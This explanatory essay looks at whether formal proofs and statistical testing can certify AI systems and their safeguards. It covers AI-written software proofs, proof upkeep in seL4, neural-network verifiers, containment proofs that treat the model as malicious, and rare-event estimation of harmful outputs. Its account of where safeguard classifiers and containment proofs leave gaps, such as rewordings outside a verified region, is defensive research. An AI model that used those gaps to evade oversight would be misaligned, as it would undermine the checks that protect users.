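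Ten months later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported proofs for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's researchers worked with Theorem, a formal methods company, and the Claude model wrote the proofs. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, or running programs on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes.

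Each fuzz test already contains a small program that passes an input to the library. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian technology news report, says that the researchers automatically converted these tests into formal specifications. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports the resulting claim that, for any input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash or a memory error. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could only ever try a tiny fraction of them.

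Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* that the proofs total about 180 million lines. They are 900 times as long as the original seL4 proof and average about 750,000 lines for each of the 239 entry points. The seL4 team produced about 10,000 lines per person-year, including time spent developing tools, and at that rate the proofs would have taken about 18,000 person-years.

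The comparison overstates what the AI achieved. Length doesn't make a proof better, and a machine has little reason to keep its proofs short. Claude also proved much less about each library than the seL4 team proved about its kernel. A compression library that returned the wrong data every time would satisfy the specification as long as it never crashed. But the new proofs go further in one respect, because they cover the compiled instructions themselves. This means they don't rely on the compiler being correct, and the libraries' developers don't have to rewrite their code in a language designed for verification.

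OpenNET reports that Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One bug in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, was a buffer overflow, which lets a program write past the end of its allotted memory. These bugs are a fairer measure of the value of proof than seL4's 144, because OSS-Fuzz had already run extensive automatic tests on the libraries.

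Two smaller results went beyond proving the absence of crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format conforms to the published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for a subset of the Python language and proved that it follows a formal description of Python's behavior. That proof relies on the description being accurate, so the researchers ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The two interpreters agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the differences were known edge cases.

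The guarantees have several limits:

- They apply to programs compiled for RISC-V, a processor design. The same library compiled for another processor contains different instructions and needs its own proof.
- They assume a mathematical model of the processor and of Linux, and exclude faulty hardware.
- They exclude errors that arise when several threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) interfere with one another, and errors from code that the program loads only when it runs.
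- They cover only the parts of each library that the fuzz tests reach.

The exclusion of threads matters most to an AI laboratory, because software that serves a model to many users handles their requests in parallel. A laboratory could use this method today on the library that reads an uploaded file, but the code that routes thousands of simultaneous answers is harder to prove correct. None of these projects tried to prove anything about a model's weights.

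### What AI-written proofs cost

The fullest accounts of AI-assisted proof come from a single researcher. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) describes directing a small group of Claude agents on ordinary consumer subscriptions, with no human reviewing any proof. In 37 days the agents made 2,087 commits, or saved sets of changes, to a repository of mathematical proofs. In the last week they also built a compiler with machine-checked proofs, wrote a small operating program and designed a computer chip.

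Hickey measured about the last five days of the work. In that time the agents wrote 28 million tokens (the word fragments that models produce), including all the planning and discussion, and added 56,951 lines to the proofs. That is about 490 tokens per line, though Hickey's own figure of 376 does not match these totals. Hickey was engaged for about 37 of the 117 hours, so the agents added about 1,500 lines per hour of human attention. The seL4 team wrote about six lines per hour, assuming a person-year of 1,700 hours. Lines from the two projects are hardly equivalent, but differences in style are unlikely to explain all of such a large gap.

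These tokens have no dollar price. Hickey paid a flat subscription and states that nobody can derive a cost per theorem from the records. The team calculated the overhead that verification added to the work and published the ratio internally, but withdrew it the same day after a second run changed the result by a factor of 52. In one of three runs, the overhead was between 10 and 100 times, a range the original claim had ruled out.

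This retraction weakens the paper's main economic claim, that at the speed of AI, verification stops being a burden and becomes essential to productivity. Hickey has good evidence that one person can direct far more work when a checker replaces the review of proofs. But the evidence comes from one specialist with decades of experience in formal methods, and it doesn't include a comparison with the same work done without proofs. The chip is also less thoroughly verified than the title suggests. In the design that Hickey first submitted for manufacture, only 288 of the 902 flip-flops, the circuits that store a chip's state, came from designs with machine-checked proofs. AI agents wrote the rest in an ordinary hardware language.

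*claude vs student rocq proof* reports the cost of a less successful effort, in which Claude worked for four days in April, running through the night and sometimes as several agents in parallel. It made more than 3,000 attempts to get the proof through the checker, at a total cost of about $3,000. Five intermediate results still had no proof at the end. Claude kept producing scripts that nearly worked, so nobody could tell whether another hundred dollars would finish the job. A budget for AI-written proofs therefore has to cover failed efforts like this one as well as successful ones.

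category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a modest proof for a blockchain: any transaction that the system accepts must be able to pay its fees. An expert needed four weeks for it in July 2025. The company now thinks that AI agents could do more than 95% of the work, but it has not repeated the proof to find out.

### Whether the cost moves to specifications

Kleppmann expected that once machines could write proofs, the challenge would become defining what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus reported in *The proof is in the spec* (September 2026) that this had happened. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells expertise in specifications and so has an interest in the claim, but their example is fair. The head of Anthropic's Claude Code team had asked Claude to formalize part of Anthropic's own software, and a couple of short prompts produced 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach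 and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but point out that finding them does not show that the remaining code is correct, which would require someone to decide what "correct" means.

The seL4 project offers a rough test. The team spent four person-months on the top-level specification and 11 person-years on the proof. If the proof had taken no work, the whole kernel would have taken 2.5 person-years, less than the estimate for an ordinary kernel. The specification's share of the labor would have risen from about 2.5% to 13%, but it would still have taken only four person-months.

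A specification can be hard to review. The one for seL4 has 4,900 lines, more than half as many as the C code, and is written in a notation that few programmers can read. The original version also needed about 300 changes after the team tried to prove the design against it. Some only made the proof more convenient, but others corrected real mistakes. Making proofs easier to produce should therefore improve specifications too, because an author could test a draft against the code in hours and see where the two disagree.

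A failed proof cannot reveal a requirement that nobody wrote down. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* describes an attack on a verified compression program. A machine-checked proof showed that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. Over a weekend, a Claude agent ran more than 105 million fuzz tests and found no memory errors in the code generated from the verified program, but it found two bugs elsewhere. Both lay outside the proof, according to the conclusion that jmason.ie (2026) quotes. One was a buffer overflow in the runtime, the supporting code that every program in the same language depends on. The other let an attacker disable the program and came from a missing specification. The theorem covers only data that the program itself has compressed, but an attacker can send it anything.

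Hickey's experience supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Over two weeks the agents recorded about 255 errors, including claims broader than their evidence and theorems that did not state what their author intended. No incorrect proof entered the record in that time, which is good evidence that the checker works. Hickey concludes that errors occur in the statements and designs, but the record is weaker evidence of where people and AI systems make most of their mistakes, because the checker keeps out faulty proofs no matter how many are written. Hickey also sorted only the first 78 errors by type and does not claim that any one type dominates.

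The effort needed to write a specification depends largely on whether there is already something to base it on. "This program never crashes" means nearly the same thing for every program, which is why Anthropic could generate specifications for 123 libraries from their fuzz tests. When the task is to translate a program into another language, the original serves as the specification. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a tool that automatically derives the correctness requirement for each translation. Theorem put the human effort for one large translation at about two person-days, compared with an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand.

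AI systems can also write specifications from English descriptions. A study summarized by ScienceToStartup, a site that rates research for its commercial potential, found that Claude's specifications were arguably valid for 98.8% of the problems in a test set. A stricter automatic comparison with the set's own specifications accepted 81.3%. Some of the difference may be due to legitimate alternatives, but a person who knows what the program is for has to decide which ones qualify. Programming exercises are also easier to specify than a commercial product, because they are designed to have clear answers.

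Hickey's method gives that person less to read. Before any work starts, an agent interviews the human about the goal and looks for gaps and contradictions in the answers. Afterward, the agents restate each theorem in simpler terms, with a proof that the restatement follows from the original. The simpler version may leave something out, but everything in it has been proved.

For the laboratory with a new classifier, the specification might begin as one sentence, "No answer reaches a user until the classifier has scored it." Somebody must then decide whether "answer" includes words shown on screen while the model is still writing, text the model sends to a search engine, and an error message that quotes part of a blocked reply. Each choice produces a different theorem, and the checker would accept a valid proof of any of them. Making these decisions might take a few days, but the people making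 them need to know how the product works and how someone would try to abuse it.

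## What happens to a proof when the system changes

A machine-checked proof applies only to the exact version of the program it was written for. An edited program needs its own proof that it meets the specification. Engineers usually begin by running the old proof script on the new code. If the checker accepts it, extending the guarantee to the new code takes only some computing time. Potts, Bourquin and colleagues (2014), in *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels*, contrast this with conventional certification, where people must revalidate the system after every change. Several of them worked for General Dynamics, which sold a related kernel.

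When the checker rejects the script, the new program may be wrong, or it may be correct but written in a form that the script can't handle. Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, measured how often proofs fail on correct programs. They rewrote small programs, used the Lean prover to confirm that the old and new versions were equivalent, and ran the old proofs on 458 new versions. Storing a result under a temporary name before returning it broke no proofs. When they moved all or part of a function into a separate helper function, about 4% of the proofs written by people still worked, compared with 13% to 27% of the proofs from three specialized AI provers.

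A typical script starts by replacing the function's name with its definition. After the change, the definition contains only a call to the helper, so the next step has nothing to simplify. Such failures are common but often easy to fix. Mandiga and Li tried changing one name in the script, which repaired 51 of 54 human-written proofs and 58 of 85 AI-written ones. Most of their programs had no more than eight lines, though, and the proof for a large system can fail for deeper reasons.

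### Why some small edits are expensive

Klein and colleagues recorded what several kinds of change to the seL4 kernel cost:

| Change | Work on the code | Work on the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Local optimization | Small | Small, roughly in proportion to the edit |
| New system call (a request that programs can make to the kernel) combining existing ones | One day | Under one person-week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
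| Reply capabilities | Under 5% of the code | About one person-year |

Local optimizations need little new proof work because the proof connects the C code to the specification through a detailed design. If an engineer speeds up one function and leaves the design alone, only the link between that function and its part of the design has to be proved again. Anything the team has proved about the specification also still holds after any edit that leaves the specification unchanged. In *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues explain that they later proved security properties, such as that one program cannot read another's data without permission, about the specification because this was much easier than proving them about the code.

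A capability is a token that entitles a program to use some part of the system. To speed up calls between programs, the team added a new kind, called reply capabilities. The addition was small, but it made an invariant false that proofs throughout the kernel relied on, so restoring the proof took 17% of the original effort. Adding interrupts, page tables and address spaces changed 12% of the existing prototype and added another 37%, yet the old invariants needed only minor adjustments. That work took about 32% of the time already spent on verification, mainly to prove that the whole kernel preserved many new invariants. Relative to the amount of code involved, reply capabilities took several times as much work.

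Verification also removes a common reason for changing software, since the team no longer has to fix implementation bugs in the verified code. Even so, the team limits what it has to prove. Gerwin Klein (2015) wrote on the project's mailing list that the team had updated the proofs continually since 2009 and tried to choose changes that suited the kernel's design. It often experimented with new features without verifying them. Some stayed on an experimental branch for a while because they weren't ready to be verified, and outsiders who wanted a verified feature that the team hadn't planned had to pay for it. The proof has stayed up to date with the kernel partly because the team controls which changes reach the verified version.

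### Predicting the cost

*Provably Trustworthy Systems* reports two patterns in seL4's records that could help a project manager estimate the effort of a proof in advance. Effort rose in proportion to the number of lines of proof, and the number of lines rose with the square of the size of the statement being proved, measured by the number of distinct definitions it uses. Together, these results support the rule that verification effort grows roughly with the square of the statement's size.

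The second relation is less dependable than the first. It was much weaker until the researchers left out definitions that the proof never used, and a planner can only guess in advance which those will be. A wider study of about 200 entries in a public archive of proofs found a good fit in only about 50, although software verification was well represented among them. The studies covered only the first development of a proof, and the researchers don't claim to have a predictive model.

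The two large changes to seL4 can be used to test roughly whether the square law works for maintenance, with code size as a crude stand-in for the size of a statement. If total effort grew with the square of the amount of code, adding 37% to the code would add 88% to the effort, and adding 5% would add 10%. The recorded increases in effort were 32% and 17%. The rule overestimates the effort for the larger change by a factor of almost three and underestimates it for the smaller one, reply capabilities, because it does not depend on which invariants a change affects. Klein called predicting the cost of a new proof "a bit of a black art" because many cases are easy, but a change to something central can invalidate much of the old work.

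### Repairing proofs and generating them again

Researchers have tried to automate the repairs. Mandiga and Li describe two such tools. PUMPKIN PATCH learns how to fix a proof from related changes that people have already made, and Baldur uses a language model to rewrite a failed proof in response to the checker's error messages.

Engineers can avoid some proof repairs by generating the code and its proof together, as the Cogent compiler does for file systems. The seL4 team used a smaller tool of this kind for code that packs several pieces of data into one machine word. The tool takes a short description of the layout and generates the C code, a specification and a proof that they match. If the layout changes, an engineer edits the description and runs the tool again, but this doesn't repair any other proofs that rely on the old layout.

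AI agents can now take on much harder repairs. Wang (2026), in *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs*, describes one in unusual detail. The repair was to the proof of a verified garbage collector, a program that finds and frees memory no longer in use. To save time, this collector can process recently created objects separately from older ones. Its original proof assumed that no old object points to a newer one, which is true as long as programs never modify existing objects. A new version let programs modify them, which made the assumption false. The collector now keeps a list of pointers from old objects to newer ones, and the proof needed a new invariant stating that every such pointer is on the list.

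OpenAI's coding agent Codex proposed that invariant, and Wang judged that it was the right one. Between April 22 and May 3, 2026, the agent worked for about 59 hours, ran the proof checker more than 2,000 times and received 415 prompts from its human supervisor. The checker accepted the main theorem on April 29. Two days later, an audit found that the specification of the C code still contained the old assumption. The proof connecting the code to the theorem therefore excluded the programs that the new version was meant to support. The checker reported no error because the proof was valid for the remaining programs. Removing the assumption and tidying up took another 81 prompts.

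Like seL4's reply capabilities, this change broke a central invariant, but repairing the proof took less than two weeks, compared with a person-year for seL4. The comparison favors the agent, because people had already spent more than a year preparing the code and parts of the proof, and nobody measured how long the rest would have taken without AI. However, much of the agent's work was carrying the new invariant through many small proofs, which is slow for a person. People had to decide whether the finished theorem still meant what it should.

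### What a verifier can prove about a neural network

The seL4 team could keep most of its proof because most edits left most of the kernel unchanged. Retraining, however, can alter every weight in a model, and engineers have no fixed specification for each layer or list of invariants that training must preserve.

Some properties of a network are still provable. A neural-network verifier tries to prove that a network's outputs meet a given condition for every input in a bounded region. For an image classifier, the region might contain every version of a photo in which each color value differs from the original by at most 1/255 of its full range, and the condition might be that the label stays the same. The verifier calculates upper and lower bounds on each unit's output, layer by layer.

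Many networks use units called ReLUs, which output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. If the bounds show that a unit's input is always positive or always negative, the verifier knows which of the two the unit does. If not, the verifier can approximate the unit, which loosens the bounds, or split the problem into two cases. Splitting on 30 such units could produce more than a billion cases, so good verifiers choose carefully which units to split.

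*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning verifier settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, which its developers built in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, finished within 3% of the winner's score. AI is therefore making verifiers quicker to build, although this doesn't change what they can establish.

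The largest network had 138 million parameters (individual weights) and was used in 18 of the problems. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list the same maximum a year earlier. Language models use a design called the transformer, which is harder to verify. One set of problems used two transformers that classify images. Its designers had removed layers and other parts to make verification feasible, which left about 70,000 parameters in each network.

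The answers are also less trustworthy than a proof of seL4. One tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even the winner gave one. The organizers hope to eventually require proofs that an independent checker can inspect.

Researchers have begun verifying language models on a small scale. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tried to certify that GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, would choose the same next word if the numbers representing a prompt shifted slightly. At one setting, it succeeded for 40% of the samples. A smaller safety margin raised the figure to 54%, but some of the certificates were false, so the guarantee depends partly on a margin chosen by testing.

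Another set of problems in the competition resembles the laboratory's safeguard. A language model converts each sentence into numbers, and a classifier with about 4,000 parameters sorts the sentences using 30 of these numbers. One version handles medical questions. The designers generated rewordings of each sentence and drew the smallest box containing the resulting points. The verifier then had to prove that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box. Such a proof doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers. It also doesn't cover rewordings that land outside the box, which someone writing a jailbreak would look for.

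### Reusing a proof after the weights change

If the weights change only slightly, the old proof can at least guide the new one. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool called IVAN, which starts verifying the new network with the splits that were useful on the old one. It must still calculate new bounds for each case, because the old bounds depended on the old weights. In a small worked example, IVAN calculates bounds three times, while a verifier that starts afresh calculates them nine times. In experiments, IVAN was on average 2.4 times as fast as starting afresh for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for networks that help aircraft avoid collisions.

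*Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) describes a way to prepare for updates by proving the property for a range of values for each weight. The proof then covers any update that stays within those ranges. Wider ranges cover larger updates but loosen the bounds, and if the ranges are too wide, the verifier can't prove the property.

These methods suit small changes, such as storing the weights of an approved network at lower precision. According to *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023), the benefit of reusing a proof depends on the size of the modification. *MUC-G4* (2025) adds that removing neurons to shrink a network changes the relationships among those that remain, so the old splits may no longer be good. Reinforcement learning that teaches a model new skills has no built-in limit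 on how far the weights move. Frontier models have no original proof to reuse, so even a speedup of several times would be of little use for them.

### Why nobody can specify safe behavior

Larger verifiers wouldn't be enough, because nobody knows how to write down the property a language model should have. Image verifiers don't need a definition of a cat, because they start from a photo that a person has labeled and prove that the label stays the same for very similar photos. A claim that a language model is safe covers every possible conversation, including many unlike any example a person has judged.

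Whether an answer helps someone build a weapon depends partly on facts outside the text, such as what the reader already knows and what they do next. The same explanation of how a virus spreads could help a nurse or an attacker. A rule that bans certain words is exact, but a model can give the same help in other words. A laboratory could instead require that a second model rate every answer as harmless. This rule is also exact, but a proof would show only how the second model rates the answers, and those ratings could be wrong.

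Supporters of "guaranteed safe AI" accept that nobody can prove today's models safe and propose building systems differently. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, describes a program with three components: a mathematical model of the world in which the AI system acts, a specification of which effects on that world are acceptable, and a verifier that provides a proof or a bound on the probability of failure. The guarantee would have the advantage of not depending on testers thinking of the right attack. AI systems that write proofs also make the program less expensive than it once looked.

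The competition already includes small examples of this approach. In one set of problems, a few equations describe how a machine moves, and a neural network marks which of its states are safe. The verifier must prove that a machine starting in a safe state will only move to other safe states. Two to six numbers describe the machine's state, and the networks have at most about 4,000 parameters.

Critics doubt that the approach can extend to the most serious dangers. Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that proofs are about symbols, and that much of the physical world is too complex to model accurately enough for the proofs to be useful. To prove that a chatbot's answers will never help cause an epidemic, for example, researchers would need to model both biology and the people who read the answers. Supporters can reply that the world model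 needn't be exact if it errs on the side of caution. This is a good reply for a machine with known physics, but for a general assistant, a model cautious enough to allow for every possible reader would probably rule out many useful answers too.

### Proofs that ignore the model

Engineers can also prove properties of the software around a model without assuming anything about the model itself. Potts and colleagues explain how to do this for any system with untrusted parts. Engineers prove that the system starts with the intended components and access rights, and that the few trusted components behave correctly. They then prove that the remaining components can't violate the security property, whatever they do. Engineers assume in this last proof that those components are malicious, so it remains valid if someone replaces them.

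An American military research program tried this design on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* reports that professional attackers were given full control of an onboard Linux system but couldn't break out of it to interfere with the critical parts. The same attackers had succeeded against versions of the program's vehicles that lacked these protections. Their failure suggests that the assumptions behind the proof were realistic, though it doesn't prove that the helicopter was secure.

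An AI laboratory could treat its model as malicious and prove that a program run by the model can't reach the internet, read another customer's files or alter the log of its own actions. The proof would assume nothing about the model's weights, so retraining could not invalidate it. OpenAI introduced similar separations after its security incident in 2026, but didn't claim to have proved them.

Such proofs also have gaps. The seL4 proofs don't rule out timing leaks, where one program infers a secret from how long another takes to run, and the original proof covered only a single processor. The most important gap is that access rights control where an answer can go but not what it contains, so a model allowed to talk to the public can still give someone dangerous advice.

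### The safeguard and the checkpoint

If the laboratory with two changes waiting replaced both the checkpoint and the classifier, a proof that no answer reaches a user unscored would still hold, provided that the new classifier returns its score in the same format. A product change could be more disruptive. Showing answers word by word as the model writes them might take an edit of only a few lines, but the proof may assume throughout that an answer is complete before the classifier sees it. The edit would then break an invariant, as reply capabilities did, and someone would also have to decide what the new theorem should promise about an answer that the classifier blocks halfway through.

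The engineers may be able to prove that the new classifier gives consistent answers near some known examples, if the part they verify is small enough. They can't prove that it recognizes every dangerous request. For the retrained checkpoint, they have no earlier proof to update and no exact statement of safety to prove, so that part of the certificate has to be based on testing.

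## How many tests it takes to rule out a rare failure

Suppose testers give the retrained checkpoint 3,000 tasks and it completes all of them safely. If it fails on a fraction p of tasks, the chance that it completes n tasks in a row safely is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when np reaches ln 20, or about 3. After n tasks without a failure, testers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 3,000 tasks, the limit is about one failure in 1,000.

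"95% confident" means that if the true failure rate were at or above the limit, a run with no failures would occur at most one time in 20. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the limit, because that also depends on what the testers knew beforehand. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, so testers need about 50% more trials.

### What a clean record costs

The table applies the rule at two example prices, 10 cents for a short exchange and $10 for a long task in which the model works as an agent with tools.

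| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Cost at 10 cents | Cost at $10 | Failures per billion uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $300 | $30,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $30,000 | $3 million | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | $300,000 | $30 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | $300 million | $30 billion | 1 |

The last column matters because people send language models billions of queries a day, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. A thousand failures a day might be tolerable if they were rude replies, but not if they were usable recipes for a pathogen.

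One failure in 3 million trials raises the limit on the failure rate to about 1.6 in a million, and testers who want to keep the original claim need about 4.7 million trials in total with no second failure. If the laboratory repairs the fault instead, it has a new version, and strictly speaking the count starts again from zero.

Each answer must also be graded, and with 3 million answers the grader will usually be another model. A grader that wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000 produces 300 false alarms for people to review. A grader that misses half of the real failures doubles the number of trials needed.

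Running tests in parallel shortens the delay but doesn't change the compute bill. If each agent task lasts an hour, 3 million tasks would take 342 years one after another, but 12.5 days on 10,000 copies of the model.

### The classic case against relying on tests

The same calculation applies in aviation, where the targets are much stricter. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight computer with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the computer would fail on average once in 10 billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait about 1.14 million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait about 114 years.

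Butler and Finelli also asked whether engineers could fix bugs as they appeared and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the share of inputs that caused a failure fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with a different argument. They imagined a tester who knows only that a program has run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is then t₀/(t₀ + t), so it has an even chance of lasting another t₀ hours. A tester who wants an even chance of a billion more hours without failure must first observe a billion such hours. Repairs don't avoid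 the problem, because a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, and only another long run without failure can show that it hasn't. The same is true of retraining a model, even to make it safer.

The argument is weaker for most claims about AI models. A flight computer handles about ten inputs a second, so the aviation target allows only about three failures per quadrillion inputs. A limit of one failure in a million tasks is hundreds of millions of times less demanding. Butler and Finelli also found an exception for systems that receive few inputs in use and run quickly in tests. If a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the first failure is expected after 1.3 years of testing.

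In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their earlier paper and denied ever setting a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. What testers can show depends on how much testing they can do, and faster computers had already made very long simulated tests feasible. Doubts then shifted to whether the simulation was realistic and whether the program grading the results was correct. The old limit still holds for long agent tasks, since few laboratories would spend $30 billion to check one checkpoint.

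### Starting with some evidence

Testers usually know something about a system before they test it, and in Littlewood and Strigini's model this prior evidence can count like extra clean trials. If the laboratory could justify counting 2 million clean trials of its old checkpoint toward the new one, it would need only another million to support a limit of one in a million on the failure rate. That would save $200,000 on short exchanges or $20 million on agent tasks.

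It is hard to justify how much trials of an old version should count toward certifying a new one. They count for more if engineers have only corrected a spelling mistake in the system prompt than if they have retrained the model, but Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

A laboratory's record of a few safe releases does little to rule out a rare failure. After n successes in n attempts, and with no other information, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten safe releases therefore give the eleventh about a 92% chance of being safe, which leaves an 8% chance of failure, far above one in a million.

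According to the 2011 paper, proofs give evidence about whether a program has any faults, but little about how often a faulty program would fail. They can therefore support claims about the code around a model, but not about the model's answers.

### Searching where failures are likely

Testers can reduce the number of tests further by sampling from a version of the model that fails more often. Angell and colleagues build a deliberately unsafe version by adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity. They then weight each sampled answer to correct for that version's worse behavior. If a harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely from the unsafe version as from the original, each appearance counts as one thousandth of a failure.

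On a set of 313 harmful requests, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling to give similar estimates. The experiment also showed that a quick test can miss most of the requests that sometimes get harmful answers. The open model Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when the researchers took only its most likely reply. When they drew 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

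If the same saving applied to agent tasks, the $30 million test would cost between $1.5 million and $3 million. That is a big assumption, since Angell and colleagues studied single questions put to fairly small models that don't reason before answering. Their method also requires the model's weights, which an outside tester may not have.

The main danger is that the unsafe version seldom produces some kind of failure that the original does produce. According to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), most test runs then miss that kind of failure and give too low an estimate, while an occasional run finds one and gives it an enormous weight.

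*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses no second model. Testers start many answers at once and periodically shift their samples toward the unfinished answers that look most likely to end in failure. Methods like this break a rare event into more common steps. A one-in-a-million event might consist of six steps that each have a one-in-ten chance, and testers can measure each step with far fewer samples.

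Methods for estimating the probability of rare failures are promising but new. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) tried to estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion in tiny models with one to four layers. Some existing methods often found no failures and returned an estimate of zero, while another tended to estimate too high. Parulekar and Liu suggest that auditors checking for catastrophic risks may prefer the method that overestimates. A certificate based on a mistaken estimate of zero would be worse than one based on no estimate, because the signer would think that someone had checked the risk.

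### Extrapolating from the worst cases

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, use a small test to predict failures in a much larger deployment. They first estimate the probability p that the model misbehaves on each test query, which may be tiny but not zero. They convert each probability into a score, −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest. The logarithm of the share of queries above a given score often falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. Extending the line from 1,000 queries predicts how likely the model is to misbehave on the worst query in 100,000.

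Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of the misuse cases. In tests of the worst query, the method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. A factor of ten is a wide margin of error for a certificate, but a laboratory can still use the forecast to learn that a problem absent from its tests will probably appear after release.

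The reduction in computation is smaller than the hundredfold difference in queries suggests. To measure the probability that a query produces any useful harmful answer, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 replies per query. At that rate, 900 queries require 90,000 replies, as many as asking 90,000 queries once each. In most of their experiments they avoided this by reading the probability of one specific harmful answer directly from the model, which leaves out other answers that would be just as harmful. Targeted sampling like that developed by Angell and colleagues could reduce the number of replies needed without limiting the measurement to one specific answer.

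The forecasts cover at most a thousandfold increase in scale, and they assume later queries will be the same kind as those in the test.

### Checking a model's confidence

Some claims take many more trials than a simple count of failures. Jason Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, analyzes calibration, which is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated model that is 90% sure of its answers gets 90% of them right. Wang proves that, apart from constants and a logarithmic factor, no method using randomly chosen test questions can measure calibration error more finely than this in the worst case:

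(Lε/m)^(1/3)

Here ε is the share of questions the model gets wrong, m is the number of test questions with known answers, and L limits how sharply the gap between confidence and accuracy can change as confidence changes. Because of the cube root, halving this error floor takes eight times as many questions. Llama-3.1-405B incorrectly answered 16% of the 14,042 questions in MMLU, an exam-style benchmark. With Wang's estimate of L, the floor is about 2.5 percentage points, while the same test can measure the model's accuracy to within about 0.6 points.

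Wang calls an audit meaningful only if the floor is below the model's error rate, ε. That requires more than about L/ε² questions, so a model that errs half as often needs four times as many. With L equal to 1 and an error rate of one in 1,000, a calibration audit needs about a million questions, while the rule of three requires 3,000 trials without a failure to support an upper limit at that rate. Testers can reduce the million to on the order of 1,000 by choosing questions according to the model's confidence. Wang's result applies to calibration, not to tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests or stays within its permissions.

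Wang also claims that audits stop being meaningful for models above about 10 million parameters. The formula for this limit is N* = (c₀²M/L)^(1/(2α)), where M is the number of labeled questions, and c₀ and α describe how errors fall as models grow. With Wang's inputs of α = 0.5, c₀ = 1, L = 1 and M = 14,000, the exponent is 1 and the limit is 14,000 parameters. A table in the paper's appendix also gives 14,000, so the figure of 10 million appears to be a mistake.

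Neither number is a useful limit. The inputs imply that a model's error rate is one divided by the square root of its size, or fewer than two errors per million questions for a model with 405 billion parameters. Wang measured an error rate of 16%, about 100,000 times higher. At the measured rate, the criterion requires only about 55 questions, far fewer than the 14,042 in MMLU.

The paper's idea that audits expire is more useful. If calibration can drift by λ a month and the certificate allows an error of δ, the audit is valid for δ/λ months. For medical AI, Wang assumes a drift of one percentage point a month and an allowed error of two points, so the audit lasts two months. For financial trading, it lasts 17 hours. These durations are only illustrations because the drift rates are assumed, but a laboratory could measure its own rate and put an expiry date on the certificate. The formula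 suits gradual changes in how people use a model, but not the release of a new checkpoint, which can change the model's behavior in a day.

### When more trials add little

The rule of three assumes that each trial is an independent draw from the situations the model will meet in use. If failures depend mainly on the prompt, running 1,000 prompts 3,000 times each is closer to 1,000 trials than to 3 million, and the limit is three prompts in 1,000. Angell and colleagues found that an innocent rewording of one request raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in 8 million to 28%. Real users will phrase things in ways that no test set contains. Littlewood and Strigini had warned that a reliability figure applies to a program in a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to convert it for another.

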